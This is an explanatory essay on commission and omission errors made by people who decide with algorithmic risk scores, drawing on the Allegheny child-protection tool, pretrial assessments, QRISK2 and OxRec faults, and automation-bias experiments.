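# Commission and omission errors by people who decide with algorithmic risk scores

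## Risk scores, human decisions and the two kinds of error

A risk score is a number that a computer calculates from recorded data to estimate how likely a bad outcome is, such as a defendant failing to appear in court, a patient deteriorating or a child coming to serious harm at home. Judges, police officers, clinicians and child protection hotline staff see these scores when making decisions, and they usually have some freedom to disregard them. A person who follows a wrong score can make two kinds of error. A commission error is acting against someone, or intervening in a case, because the score was too high, as when a hotline worker has a family investigated without cause. An omission error is failing to act on a high-risk case because the score was too low or the system did not flag the case, as when nobody visits a child who is in danger.

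### How a score becomes a recommendation

Much of the field evidence on these errors comes from one hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the department's public page on the model, describes it as a support for professional judgement and not a replacement. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, hotline staff either screen the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Regulations remove this choice for some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse. For the others the county has discretion, and its intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024).

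*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the pipeline as it ran from August 2016 to the end of 2017. The hotline worker hears the allegation and can look up everyone involved in the county's records, which hold hundreds of data elements on past welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. Using the same records, the tool runs two statistical models for each child in the report. The placement model estimates the probability that the child will be placed in out-of-home care, and the re-referral model estimates the probability that somebody will report the child again. The tool converts each probability into a whole-number score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score across both models and all the children.

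*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two children. The older scores 12 on the placement model and 15 on the re-referral model, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The worker sees 15, the highest of the four scores.

That 15 is a rank, not a probability. Each score on the scale covers 5% of the children's records, so a child with a 20 is in the 5% with the highest predicted probability, whatever that probability is. Scores of 18 to 20 therefore cover the top 15% of children. They cover more than 15% of reports, because one high-scoring child is enough to give the whole report a high score. If two siblings' scores were independent, the probability that a report naming both would reach 18 on a single model would be 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. Siblings share much of their recorded history, so the real figure for such pairs should be between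 15% and 28%.

A risk score becomes a recommendation only when the system has a threshold, a score at or above which it flags a case or applies a default action. In the original Allegheny design, the system labeled a report "mandatory screen-in" if at least one child had a placement score of 18 or higher, and the hotline worker then needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. The threshold applied only to the placement model, so a worker could see a score of 19 from the re-referral model without the label.

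The county has changed these rules more than once. Version 2 of the tool, which followed the first after November 2018, dropped the re-referral model, partly because its high scores could reflect custody disputes that produce repeated calls about the same issue. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe two protocols that came with Version 2. The high-risk protocol set the default to screening in when a report scored above 17 and included a child aged 16 or younger, which covered 24% of all reports. The low-risk protocol displayed "recommended screen out" when the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12 years old, which covered 4%. For the remaining 72%, the worker saw a number on a bar running from green to red and no recommendation. By 2024, according to Allegheny County DHS, the low-risk default applied to scores up to 12 when every child was 7 or older. This rule covers more families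 than the old one, so wrongly low scores can now set the default in more cases.

The threshold also determines the mix of mistakes. With the same model, lowering the threshold catches more dangerous cases but flags more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse, and no threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake unless the model separates the two groups perfectly.

An override is a human decision that departs from what the score recommends. Overrides were common in Allegheny County, even for reports flagged as "mandatory". Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the flag set a default action that staff did not have to follow, and reports that staff concurred on 61% of flagged reports between December 2016 and November 2018. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff screened in 66% of reports labelled mandatory, after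 excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate and reports on families already under investigation. In an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues, cited in the county's 2024 paper, supervisors overrode about a quarter. The samples differ, and none of the figures shows whether the overrides were good decisions.

### From the cockpit to the hotline

The two errors got their names in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people monitoring a flight system alongside an automated aid that detected most but not all problems. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on that work, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an automated directive or warning without verifying it against other available information, or despite contradictory information.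 *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the phrase "automation bias" to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in simulated flight.

Both definitions suit an alarm, which either issues a message or stays silent. People make a commission error when they obey a false message, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the alarm stayed silent. Later authors kept these terms. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that combined two separate lines of research, describes automation bias as producing both omission and commission errors whenever decision aids are imperfect. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies the idea to language models that use software tools, still defines commission as following incorrect advice and omission as missing problems that the aid did not flag.

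Risk scores fit this scheme less neatly. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined an omission error at the hotline as screening out a report that the tool displayed as low-risk when the model, with correct inputs, rated it higher. A commission error was screening in a report displayed as high-risk when the model rated it lower. This definition of commission matches the one used for cockpits, but the definition of omission does not, because a low score is also a displayed message. If a worker sees a 3 and closes the report, one could fairly say that she followed bad advice from the system, which is a commission error under the older wording. That description fits even better when the screen reads "recommended screen out" and the software has already selected that option.

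Some cases at the hotline do resemble the silent alarm. In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the tool showed no score for 7.5% of reports, because it was designed to score only those with sufficient information. A large group of reports had a modest score and no label, which falls between showing no score and explicitly recommending that the report be closed.

Meyer, in a distinction that Alberdi and colleagues take up, uses "compliance" for acting on a warning and "reliance" for taking no action because the system indicates that things are fine. Undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance to omission errors. The system can indicate that things are fine by staying silent or by showing a green number, and in both cases the person takes no action on a dangerous case. Classifying errors by what the person does, not by whether the machine displayed something,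 separates them in the way that matters to the people affected. However, studies that count any acceptance of wrong advice as "commission" may include cases in which the advice was to do nothing, and their results then bear partly on omission errors as defined here. To tell which error a study observed, readers need to check how it worded its outcome measure.

The move to scores also changed the comparison with unaided work. Skitka could compare omission errors with and without the aid, because a gauge can drift into the red zone either way. She regarded commission errors as "only logically possible" with an aid present, because without one there was no false directive to obey. A hotline worker, however, can send an investigator to a harmless family without any score. According to Allegheny County DHS, before the county had the tool, its staff screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports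 and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. Both needless interventions and missed dangers occurred before the tool, so it helps to reserve a separate term, score-induced error, for an error that the same person would not have made without the score.

### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it against other available information. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat them as opposing phenomena, with automation bias degrading decisions through over-compliance and algorithm aversion through under-compliance. The human factors literature has older terms for much the same contrast. Alberdi and colleagues, following Parasuraman and Riley, call over-reliance on automation "misuse"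 and ignoring it "disuse".

Research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis in cockpits, hospitals and plant control rooms, where a fault or disease is either present or not and a person could in principle find out. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly studied forecasts of what people will do, such as how students will perform on an MBA course or whether defendants will return to court. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task, along with the level of automation, indicates whether automation bias or algorithm aversion will dominate. Hotline screening has features of both types of task. The outcome is in the future, as in forecasting, but a worker can check many of the score's inputs today by opening the family's file.

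A tool's past reliability also affects how people use it. People rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat the same mistake, but consistent accuracy seems to make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites Lyell and Coiera's finding that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A better model would then produce fewer wrong scores, but its users would catch a smaller share of them. Whether total errors fall depends on which change is larger.

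Neither bias is the same as an error. A hotline worker may read the file, listen carefully to the caller, find nothing that contradicts a low score and close the report. If the score is wrong, she has made an omission error without any automation bias. Alberdi and colleagues warn against inferring complacency from such errors. In their case study, radiologists who read mammograms with computer prompts showed signs of automation bias even though they said they mistrusted the tool. Counting errors shows that people followed wrong scores, but not that they were lazy or credulous, so a remedy aimed at laziness may miss the cause.

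Algorithm aversion also causes mistakes, which should be counted separately. Suppose the score is a correct 19, but the worker distrusts it and persuades her supervisor to close the report, and the child comes to harm. This looks like an omission error because nobody acted on a high-risk case, but the score was right and following it would have protected the child. This mistake is a wrongful override. Screening in a family with a correctly low score because the caller sounded alarming, when nothing else supported the alarm, is also a wrongful override. Wrongful overrides and score-following errors call for opposite remedies, since encouraging people to depart from the score more often will tend to reduce score-following errors and increase wrongful overrides. If an agency mixes the two in one tally of "dangerous cases screened out", it can't tell from the tally whether to encourage or discourage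 departures from the score.

### Wrong compared with what?

All these definitions lean on the word "wrong", and researchers measure it in at least three ways that can disagree about the same report.

A displayed score can be judged too high or too low by comparing it with the recalculated score, the number the model gives when its inputs are computed correctly. De-Arteaga and colleagues could make this comparison because a technical fault had led the Allegheny tool to display some incorrect scores. The recalculated score is available for every scored report, whether or not anyone investigated, and without a two-year wait. But the comparison tests only whether the tool worked as designed. The recalculated score is itself an imperfect prediction. For version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues report an area under the curve of about 76%, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly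 chosen child who later entered placement above a randomly chosen child who did not. Random ranking would achieve 50%.

Most people judge whether a score was right by the later outcome. In Allegheny, the main measure of that outcome is court-ordered removal from home within two years, which stands in for serious abuse or neglect but is not identical to it. If 30 of every 100 reports with a given score end in removal, the score may describe that group's risk perfectly, yet the other 70 families will appear to have been wrongly flagged. De-Arteaga and colleagues call this uncertainty irreducible, meaning that any predictive model, human or machine, will make such mistakes. The screening decision itself also helps determine whether anyone ever observes the true outcome, a problem known as selective labels.

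A decision can also be compared with the best one that could have been made on the information available at the time. Besides risk, workers have to consider the agency's resources, any recent investigation of the same family and what the caller said, so De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that a worker may trust the score and still reasonably decline to act on it. The best decision also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a child is in danger, *b* the harm that an investigation averts if so, and *c* the burden that an investigation imposes either way. Investigating is worthwhile when *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, that is, when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*. If the burden is a tenth of the harm averted, the break-even probability is 10%. Screening in a family with a 15% risk is then the right decision, although 85 of every 100 such investigations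 will find no danger. This yardstick is difficult to apply because somebody has to choose values for *b* and *c*, and reasonable people will choose different ones.

Suppose the screen shows a score of 6 for a report about a four-year-old, but the correct calculation would have given 19. The worker closes the report, and two years later the child is still safely at home. The worker's decision was an omission error judged by the recalculated score, but not judged by the outcome. Whether it was an error compared with the best decision available depends on what the caller told her and what the file contained, so a reviewer would have to read both.

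In the cockpit experiments, participants knew that their gauges were always accurate. A single gauge reading therefore showed whether the aid was wrong, whether there was a problem and what the person should have done, so these three yardsticks could hardly disagree. People who use risk scores have no such gauge, which is much of the reason the research is hard to apply to them.

### A thousand reports

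An invented example shows how the counting method affects the result. Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 reports and we know which 100 are high-risk, though nobody at a real hotline could know this. The model flags 80 of the 100, so the other 20 have wrongly low scores. It also flags 180 of the remaining 900, whose scores are wrongly high. Alberdi and colleagues distinguish a tool's errors from those of the human-computer system. The 200 wrong scores here are the tool's errors, and no one has yet made a wrong decision.

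The workers follow 60% of the 180 wrongly high scores, which results in 108 commission errors, and 70% of the 20 wrongly low scores, which results in 14 omission errors. Without any score, the same workers would have screened in 72 of those 180 harmless reports and screened out 10 of those 20 dangerous ones.

| | Wrongly high scores | Wrongly low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for error | 180 | 20 |
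| Errors with the score | 108 commission | 14 omission |
| Rate per opportunity | 60% | 70% |
| Wrong decisions without the score | 72 | 10 |
| Net excess with the score | 36 | 4 |
| Net excess per opportunity | 20 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

Commission errors outnumber omission errors almost eight to one. This ratio matters to someone who has to staff the investigations or who worries about how many families face them needlessly. It is a poor guide to how people treat the scores, because most of the gap exists because there are nine times as many opportunities for commission errors as for omission errors. Dangerous cases are uncommon, so a model that flags liberally will produce far more wrongly high scores than wrongly low ones.

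The rate per opportunity removes that effect and reverses the order. Workers go along with a wrongly low score more readily than with a wrongly high one. This rate is useful for studying vigilance, but it needs careful handling because other denominators give very different impressions. The 14 omission errors are 14% of all high-risk reports but under 2% of the 740 unflagged reports. A supervisor who audits unflagged reports at random would need to read about 53 of them to expect one omission error.

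Neither figure isolates the effect of the score. The workers opened 108 needless investigations with the score and would have opened 72 without it, so attributing all 108 to the score overstates its net effect threefold. Wrong scores added a net 36 commission errors and 4 omission errors. Each increase is 20 percentage points of the reports on which that error was possible. The omission rate is higher because the workers found the 20 dangerous reports harder to judge, and got half of them wrong even without a score.

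Even the net excess can understate how many errors a score induces. A wrongly high score may lead some workers into error, but it may also seem implausible to others, who recheck the file and avoid a mistake they would otherwise have made. The net figure subtracts the second group from the first. In this example, the score could have induced anywhere from 36 to 108 commission errors and from 4 to 10 omission errors, with the totals unchanged. To narrow the range, a researcher has to record each person's judgement before the score appears. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer aids in pathology, describes a measure of this kind that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The measure counts "negative consultations", cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to erroneous output from the system. A first judgement is a reasonable but imperfect substitute for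 what the person would have decided without a score, because people who know that a score is coming may put less effort into it.

The remaining 800 reports have correct scores, so they contain no commission or omission errors in the sense used here, but workers can still wrongly override those scores. If workers screened out a quarter of the 80 correctly flagged reports, 20 high-risk cases would go uninvestigated, more than the 14 missed among reports with wrongly low scores. Whether the tool protects children on balance therefore depends on these reports as well. Suppose that without a score the workers would have screened out 30 of those 80. With the tool, they would then miss ten fewer of the correctly flagged reports and four more of those with wrongly low scores, so the hotline would miss 34 high-risk reports instead of 40.

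## How a risk score comes to be wrong

The 200 wrong scores at the invented hotline could have had several causes. A mistake can enter through the recorded data, the formula, the outcome the formula predicts or the way the software combines several results into one number. Some of these sources tend to raise scores, while others tend to lower them. A person holding the case file could notice mistakes from some sources but not from others, so asking people to review scores will not catch every mistake.

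### Faulty and outdated inputs

The simplest cause is a wrong entry. In San Francisco, judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial see a Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine factors such as age, charges and criminal history. In July 2017 police arrested a 19-year-old for gun possession, and a judge followed the assessment and released him under supervision. Police said that five days later he took part in the robbery and killing of a 71-year-old photographer. KTVU's *Twin Peaks killing raises questions on computer program that evaluates inmates* reported that he had scored six, which allowed release with conditions. The score lacked two points for an earlier incarceration in San Mateo County, which would have put him in the no-release range. The head of the non-profit that prepared the assessments said someone had miscounted the defendant's earlier days in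 jail, according to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017).

This was a single case of a wrongly low score. The non-profit acknowledged the error after the killing, and neither outlet reports who first noticed it. Someone could have noticed it in court, because the judge also had the defendant's criminal record. But when she asked the prosecutor for his position, he replied that the assessment appeared to take into account everything in his file.

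It is unclear how often such entries are wrong. A spokesman for the district attorney told reporters in 2017 that the calculations had been inaccurate "on many occasions". Years later the Sheriff's Office checked 22 assessments and judged them 98% accurate. In its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials’ (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026), San Francisco Superior Court objects that 22 is too few when the non-profit carried out 8,134 assessments in 2025, and puts the margin of error at 20 to 21%. The court was ending its relationship with the non-profit and is not a neutral critic, but the sample is small. The 98% is probably the share of individual entries that were correct, not the share of assessments without a mistake, since one faulty assessment in 22 would leave 95%. With nine factors per assessment, 2% would be about four wrong entries, possibly in four different people's scores.

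Software can also corrupt data between the patient's record and the formula. QRISK2 estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and British general practitioners use it to help decide whom to offer statins. In practices that used the SystmOne record system, the calculator took its inputs automatically from the patient's record. TPP, the system's supplier, reported that some clinical codes were missing from the tool and that TPP had then made errors in translating between two coding systems (Digital Health, *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). The faults affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients.

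TPP identified the errors in April 2016, and they could affect scores going back to 2009, according to NHS England's letter to practices, *QRISK2 review process* (Geddes, 2016). GP leaders told Pulse that pop-up alerts had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP disabled the calculator (*Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*). The medicines regulator had ordered TPP to disable it and confirmed in a statement (MHRA, 2016) that scores could be too high or too low.

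The changes were mostly small, and they mattered mainly when they moved a patient across a treatment threshold, which for statins was 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards. A score that was too low could leave a patient without a statin, and one that was too high could put a patient on a statin unnecessarily. Scores that were too high were harder to sort out afterwards. Geddes points out that statins lower cholesterol, so if a patient is already taking them, a recalculated score below 10% does not show what the score would have been without treatment.

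A doctor could have discovered the QRISK2 fault by clearing the form and typing in the patient's details, because scores calculated that way were correct. But retyping them takes the time that the automatic form was meant to save. Allegheny's incorrect scores also came from a technical fault in how the software computed the inputs.

An entry can also be out of date, even if it was accurate when recorded. A violent partner who left the home years ago may keep a family's score high, and one who moved in last month may not be in the data. A worker who checks the dates in the file can discount the partner who left, but she will learn of the new one only if somebody mentions him.

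### Families with no records

Missing records cause a different problem, because a family with unrecorded trouble looks the same in the data as a family with none. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a child protection tool in a large Colorado county. The tool used several hundred pieces of data, but most of its predictive power came from the household's past involvement with child protection. For the 29% of children in the trial without such a history, the model had to rely on whatever other data it had.

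Some families have no recorded history because they have never given cause for concern, and others because they recently arrived from another state or escaped notice. If their other data are alike, the model gives them all the same score. Suppose that 95 of 100 such families have a true risk of 1% and the other five have a true risk of 20%. An accurate model that can't tell them apart will give all 100 a risk of about 2%. It overstates the risk of the 95 families by about one percentage point and understates the risk of the other five by about 18. The large errors caused by missing records are therefore mainly underestimates, and they affect the high-risk families.

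Reading the file is little help, because it is empty too. Workers in the Colorado county could look up nearly all the information the tool used, so they could find a wrong entry but not a missing one. A worker who sees an empty file can at least tell that the low score is based on very little information. She can then ask the caller how long the family has lived in the area, or contact the agency where they lived before.

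### Facts the model never receives

The Colorado tool did not use the current allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reached the servers that calculated the scores. A family would get the same score whether the caller described an untidy kitchen or a broken arm. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a tool with the same limitation, and note in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that its predictions therefore do not fully match the legal standard for screening.

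The resulting errors can make a score too low or too high. Grimon and Mills give an example of each. A child with no history may be the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Another child may have a long history and probably a high score, although the new allegation does not legally amount to abuse or neglect. The San Francisco assessment had similar gaps. According to KTVU, it did not count being on probation, and it counted using a firearm but not carrying one. Even a correctly calculated score would therefore have left out that the defendant was on probation and had been carrying a gun.

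Human review can help most here, since the hotline worker knows what the caller said and the judge knows the charge. Its characteristic weakness is that people also respond to cues that carry little or no information. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, represents the tool's prediction as *f*(*X*), a function of the recorded data, and the judge's as *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant facts that the data omit and *ε* for the uninformative cues, or noise. A judge can use *U* to correct a score, but *ε* leads her to depart from it for no good reason. The review lists expressions of remorse under *U* and demeanour under *ε*, which suggests that relevant facts and noise can be hard to tell apart in a courtroom.

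### A target that differs from the harm

A model needs a recorded outcome to predict, but the harm people care about often goes unrecorded. The Colorado tool predicts removal to foster care within two years. Its developers chose this target because removal, although it involves some discretion, is one of the more reliable signs of severe concern in an agency's own data.

A model trained to predict removal into foster care can overstate or understate a child's risk of injury. A child whose injuries nobody connects with abuse may never be removed, so the model will tend to score similar children too low. If an agency has been quick to remove children from certain kinds of family, the model will give those families high scores even where the risk of injury is modest. Grimon and Mills did find that, among children whose workers had no access to the score, those with higher scores had more hospital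 visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. This supports using removal as the target on average, but does not identify the children for whom it is a poor guide to injury.

The choice of outcome can greatly change the measured failure rate. The San Francisco Sheriff's Office reported a 2025 "safety rate" of 94% for people under pretrial supervision, meaning that 94% were not arraigned on a new charge or a probation or parole violation. San Francisco Superior Court counted new arrests instead and got 69.5%. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the court's analysis is preliminary and counts cases rather than clients. Still, the failure rate is 6% by the first definition and about 30% by the second, so a probability that is accurate for new arraignments would be far too low for new arrests.

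An individual case file doesn't reveal this kind of error, because the score may accurately predict the outcome it was built for. To notice the error, the decision-maker has to know what that outcome is. A worker who doesn't know that a 5 refers to removal may read it as "safe" and have no reason to ask whether this child faces a danger that seldom ends in removal.

### A faulty formula

The Dutch probation service has used a tool called OxRec since 2018 to estimate the probability that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within two years. Its staff ran the tool more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security examined the software and found that it had been miscalculating since its introduction (*Risicovol algoritmegebruik*).

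The programmers had swapped two formulas, one for people in detention and one for everyone else. As a result, detained people's scores were too low and everyone else's were too high. The software also used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug problems, which lowered the scores of people who had them. Its third error was to treat anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. The swap happened to give this group the correct formula, so correcting only the swap would have made their scores too low.

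Other faults came from how the service adapted the model. The weights came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, and the service defined 11 of the 13 variables differently. For example, the Dutch version counted caring for one's own children as work, but the Swedish data did not. The software also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness and gave staff no way to enter a diagnosis, so people with conditions such as psychosis received scores that were too low.

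To estimate the combined effect, the inspectorate ran every possible combination of inputs through the software and through a corrected calculation. For general reoffending, the risk category was too low in 14.4% of combinations and too high in 6.7%. For violent reoffending, the figures were 4.2% and 1.7%. These are shares of possible inputs, not of real people. The swap raised the scores of people who were not in detention, so in a caseload made up mostly of such people, the risk category could have been too high more often than in the simulation.

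Probation officers had little chance of noticing the swap. They saw a percentage and a category but not the weights used to calculate them, and the average error for general reoffending was about five or six percentage points. To detect it, an officer would have had to recalculate the score from the published formula. The missing diagnosis was easier to allow for, since an officer might well know that a client had psychosis, but she also had to know that the software ignored it. The inspectorate found that the service had not explained the tool well enough to its staff.

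The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. The responsible minister wrote in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that nobody can now determine whether the wrong scores changed the officers' advice. So the number of wrong scores can be estimated, but not the number of commission and omission errors that followed.

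### Taking the highest score

When a report names several children, both the Allegheny and the Colorado tools emphasize the highest score. If a report names three low-risk children, and each has an independent 5% chance of a wrongly high score, the chance that at least one score is wrongly high is 14.3% (1 − 0.95³). The first Allegheny version also took the highest score across two models. Three children would then have six scores, and if the errors were still independent, the chance would rise to 26.5%.

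Wrongly low scores do not accumulate in this way. If all three children are high-risk and each has an independent 5% chance of a wrongly low score, all three scores will be too low in only one report in 8,000. In any other case, at least one child's correct score flags the report. If only one of the three is high-risk, however, the chance of missing her remains 5%, because her siblings' low scores do not flag the report.

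These figures depend on the errors being independent, but within a family they often are not. Grimon and Mills report that siblings' scores were usually highly correlated, and a mistake in the mother's record can affect every child at once. When a mistake is shared in this way, the chance of a wrongly high report stays near 5%, so the true figure for three children should lie between 5% and 14.3%. Shared mistakes also remove the protection against wrongly low scores, because a missing record for the mother can lower all three.

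Whether a worker can spot the problem depends on what the screen shows. The Colorado screen listed every child's score, so a worker could see an 18 beside two 4s and look for the reason. The original Allegheny screen showed only the highest score.

### Uncertainty that no model can remove

Even when the data, formula and target are sound, the irreducible uncertainty that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe remains. The Colorado tool displayed a predicted probability of removal alongside its score, which was less than 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. If those probabilities are exactly right, 52 of every 100 children with the highest score will not enter foster care, and fewer than 5 of every 1,000 with the lowest score will. High scores will therefore look wrong far more often than low ones when judged by outcomes, because removal is uncommon. Courts' pretrial tools have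 similar limits. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found areas under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73 for these tools, so even the best of them would rank the wrong person as riskier in roughly a quarter of randomly chosen pairs in which one person went on to fail and the other did not.

Part of this uncertainty comes from facts that the model lacks and a person may have. For example, a worker who knows what the caller said may be able to tell some of the 52 children from the other 48. The rest of the uncertainty comes from events that have not happened yet, such as a parent's relapse or a grandmother moving in to help, and reviewing the case will not reveal them.

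## How a wrong low score leads to an omission error

Suppose the score for a report about a four-year-old should have been 19 but appears on the screen as 6. The hotline worker has other reports waiting, and a 6 gives her no reason to deal with this one first. When she reaches it, she reads the allegation and the latest entry in the family's file. She isn't looking for an earlier injury or a violent former partner, so she skips the older entries that mention them. Nothing she has read contradicts the 6, so she closes the report. Unless somebody calls again, she will probably never learn that the score was wrong.

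Each of these steps is defensible. If most scores are right, spending ten extra minutes on a case scored 19 is more likely to protect a child than spending them on a case scored 6. But when the worker spends less effort on low-scored cases, she also gives up her best chance of finding the few whose scores are wrong.

A low score can make a worker less likely to read the part of the file containing the warning sign. It can also affect how she interprets what she reads, making her less likely to recognise the sign. If she reads that part with probability *r*, and recognises the sign with probability *d* once she has read it, she misses the danger with probability 1 − *rd*. Suppose that without a score *r* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.8, so she misses 28% of such cases. If a low score reduces *r* to 0.5 and *d* to 0.6, she misses 70%. Making her read every page would raise *r* to 1, but she would still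 miss 40% because *d* would still be 0.6.

### Attention and workload

The best-known explanation for the drop in *r* comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones draw attention away from the automated one. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. On this account, a worker can make an omission error without believing that the score is infallible, simply because her attention is on something else, such as the next call.

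Less is known about *d*. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to reject wrong advice and followed it anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". Those experiments concerned commission errors. Someone reassured by a low score could probably also read a warning sign without taking it in, but that is an inference.

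If attention is the cause, heavier workloads should produce more omission errors. Two articles on clinical software cite other people's findings that support this. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they have several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is especially strong under time pressure and in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases. If a model is reasonably accurate, few of the cases it scores low are dangerous, so hotline workers who review low scores constantly work under low-prevalence conditions.

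Automation bias may not require a heavy workload, however. Lyell and colleagues note that it has also appeared in some experiments where people had only one task. They suggest that the difficulty of checking the automation may matter too, and that this difficulty adds up across simultaneous tasks. If so, a worker with plenty of time but a 300-page file to check could be as prone to the bias as a busy worker with a short file.

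### What people miss when the aid is silent

Skitka compared omission errors between 40 undergraduates who had an automated aid and 40 who did not. Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took the most sustained attention. The second showed a map, and the student had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. The third held four gauges, and the student had to press a button whenever any of them entered a red zone. The fourth displayed messages from the aid and stayed empty for the unaided group.

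The flights contained 100 events that called for a response. The aid gave correct prompts for 88, a wrong instruction for six and no prompt for another six. Skitka told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate. A student who looked at the right part of the screen could therefore catch every event that the aid missed, although a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

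The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). The discussion in Skitka's report gives different figures for the same events, with 65% accuracy for the aided group, or 35% missed. The counts are more likely to be right. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), which describes the version published in a journal in 1999, also gives 41% and 3%. The counts also fit the report's totals, since the aided students responded correctly to 83.03 of the 88 ordinary events, 3.56 of the silent ones and 2.08 of those with a wrong instruction, which adds up to the reported 88.67. The 65% was probably taken by mistake from the other half of the experiment, in which the students followed 65% of the wrong instructions.

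Over all 100 events, the aided group did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. It gained about 11 correct responses from correct prompts and lost about six to the aid's two kinds of failure. In the abstract of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) instead say that participants without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of the totals in the NASA report. On average, each silent failure lost the group about as many correct responses as three correct prompts gained. Whether such an aid is worth having therefore depends on how often it fails and on how much worse the missed events are than the rest, which a count of correct responses doesn't measure.

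When asked afterwards, the students on average underestimated the aid. They thought it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Yet they missed far more of the events it failed to announce than the unaided group did. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to miss more (a correlation of 0.44). This fits the idea that people can hand over a task without believing that the machine is perfect, although students who had relied on the aid may also have described their reliance that way in hindsight.

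One result fits the attention account less well. If the aid had freed the students from watching the gauges, they should have had more attention for the joystick, but the aided group tracked the target no better. They also did not find the session easier or report less effort. Either the students did not use the attention they saved, or the tracking score was too crude to show the benefit. An agency that adopts a score to free its staff for difficult cases therefore has reason to check that the time saved on easy cases goes to the difficult ones.

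Lyell and colleagues ran a similar comparison with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. They had 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia enter a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. Every list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. An expert rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. For three patients, the software warned only about the unsafe medicine. For another three, it missed the unsafe medicine and gave a false warning about a safe one. For the remaining three, the students knew that the software was not checking anything. The students could always open a standard drug reference with one click, and they had been told to double-check the warnings against it.

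The students missed 49.1% of the unsafe prescriptions without automated checking, 8.3% with correct warnings, and 77.8% when the warning failed to appear. The last rate is 28.7 percentage points higher than the unaided rate, a relative increase of more than half, although Lyell and colleagues describe it as 28.7% more undetected errors.

| | Missed with no aid | Missed when the aid was silent | Increase | Net loss among those caught unaided |
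|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight events | 3% | 41% | 38 points | 39% |
| Lyell and colleagues, unsafe prescriptions | 49% | 78% | 29 points | 56% |

The last column divides the increase by the share that people caught without help. The medical students were poor at this task even without help, and when the software gave no warning, they missed more than half of the errors they would otherwise have caught. If they behaved the same way regardless of the software's accuracy, its warnings would reduce missed errors overall as long as it caught more than about 41% of the errors. But people tend to check less as a system becomes more accurate, so the real break-even point could be different.

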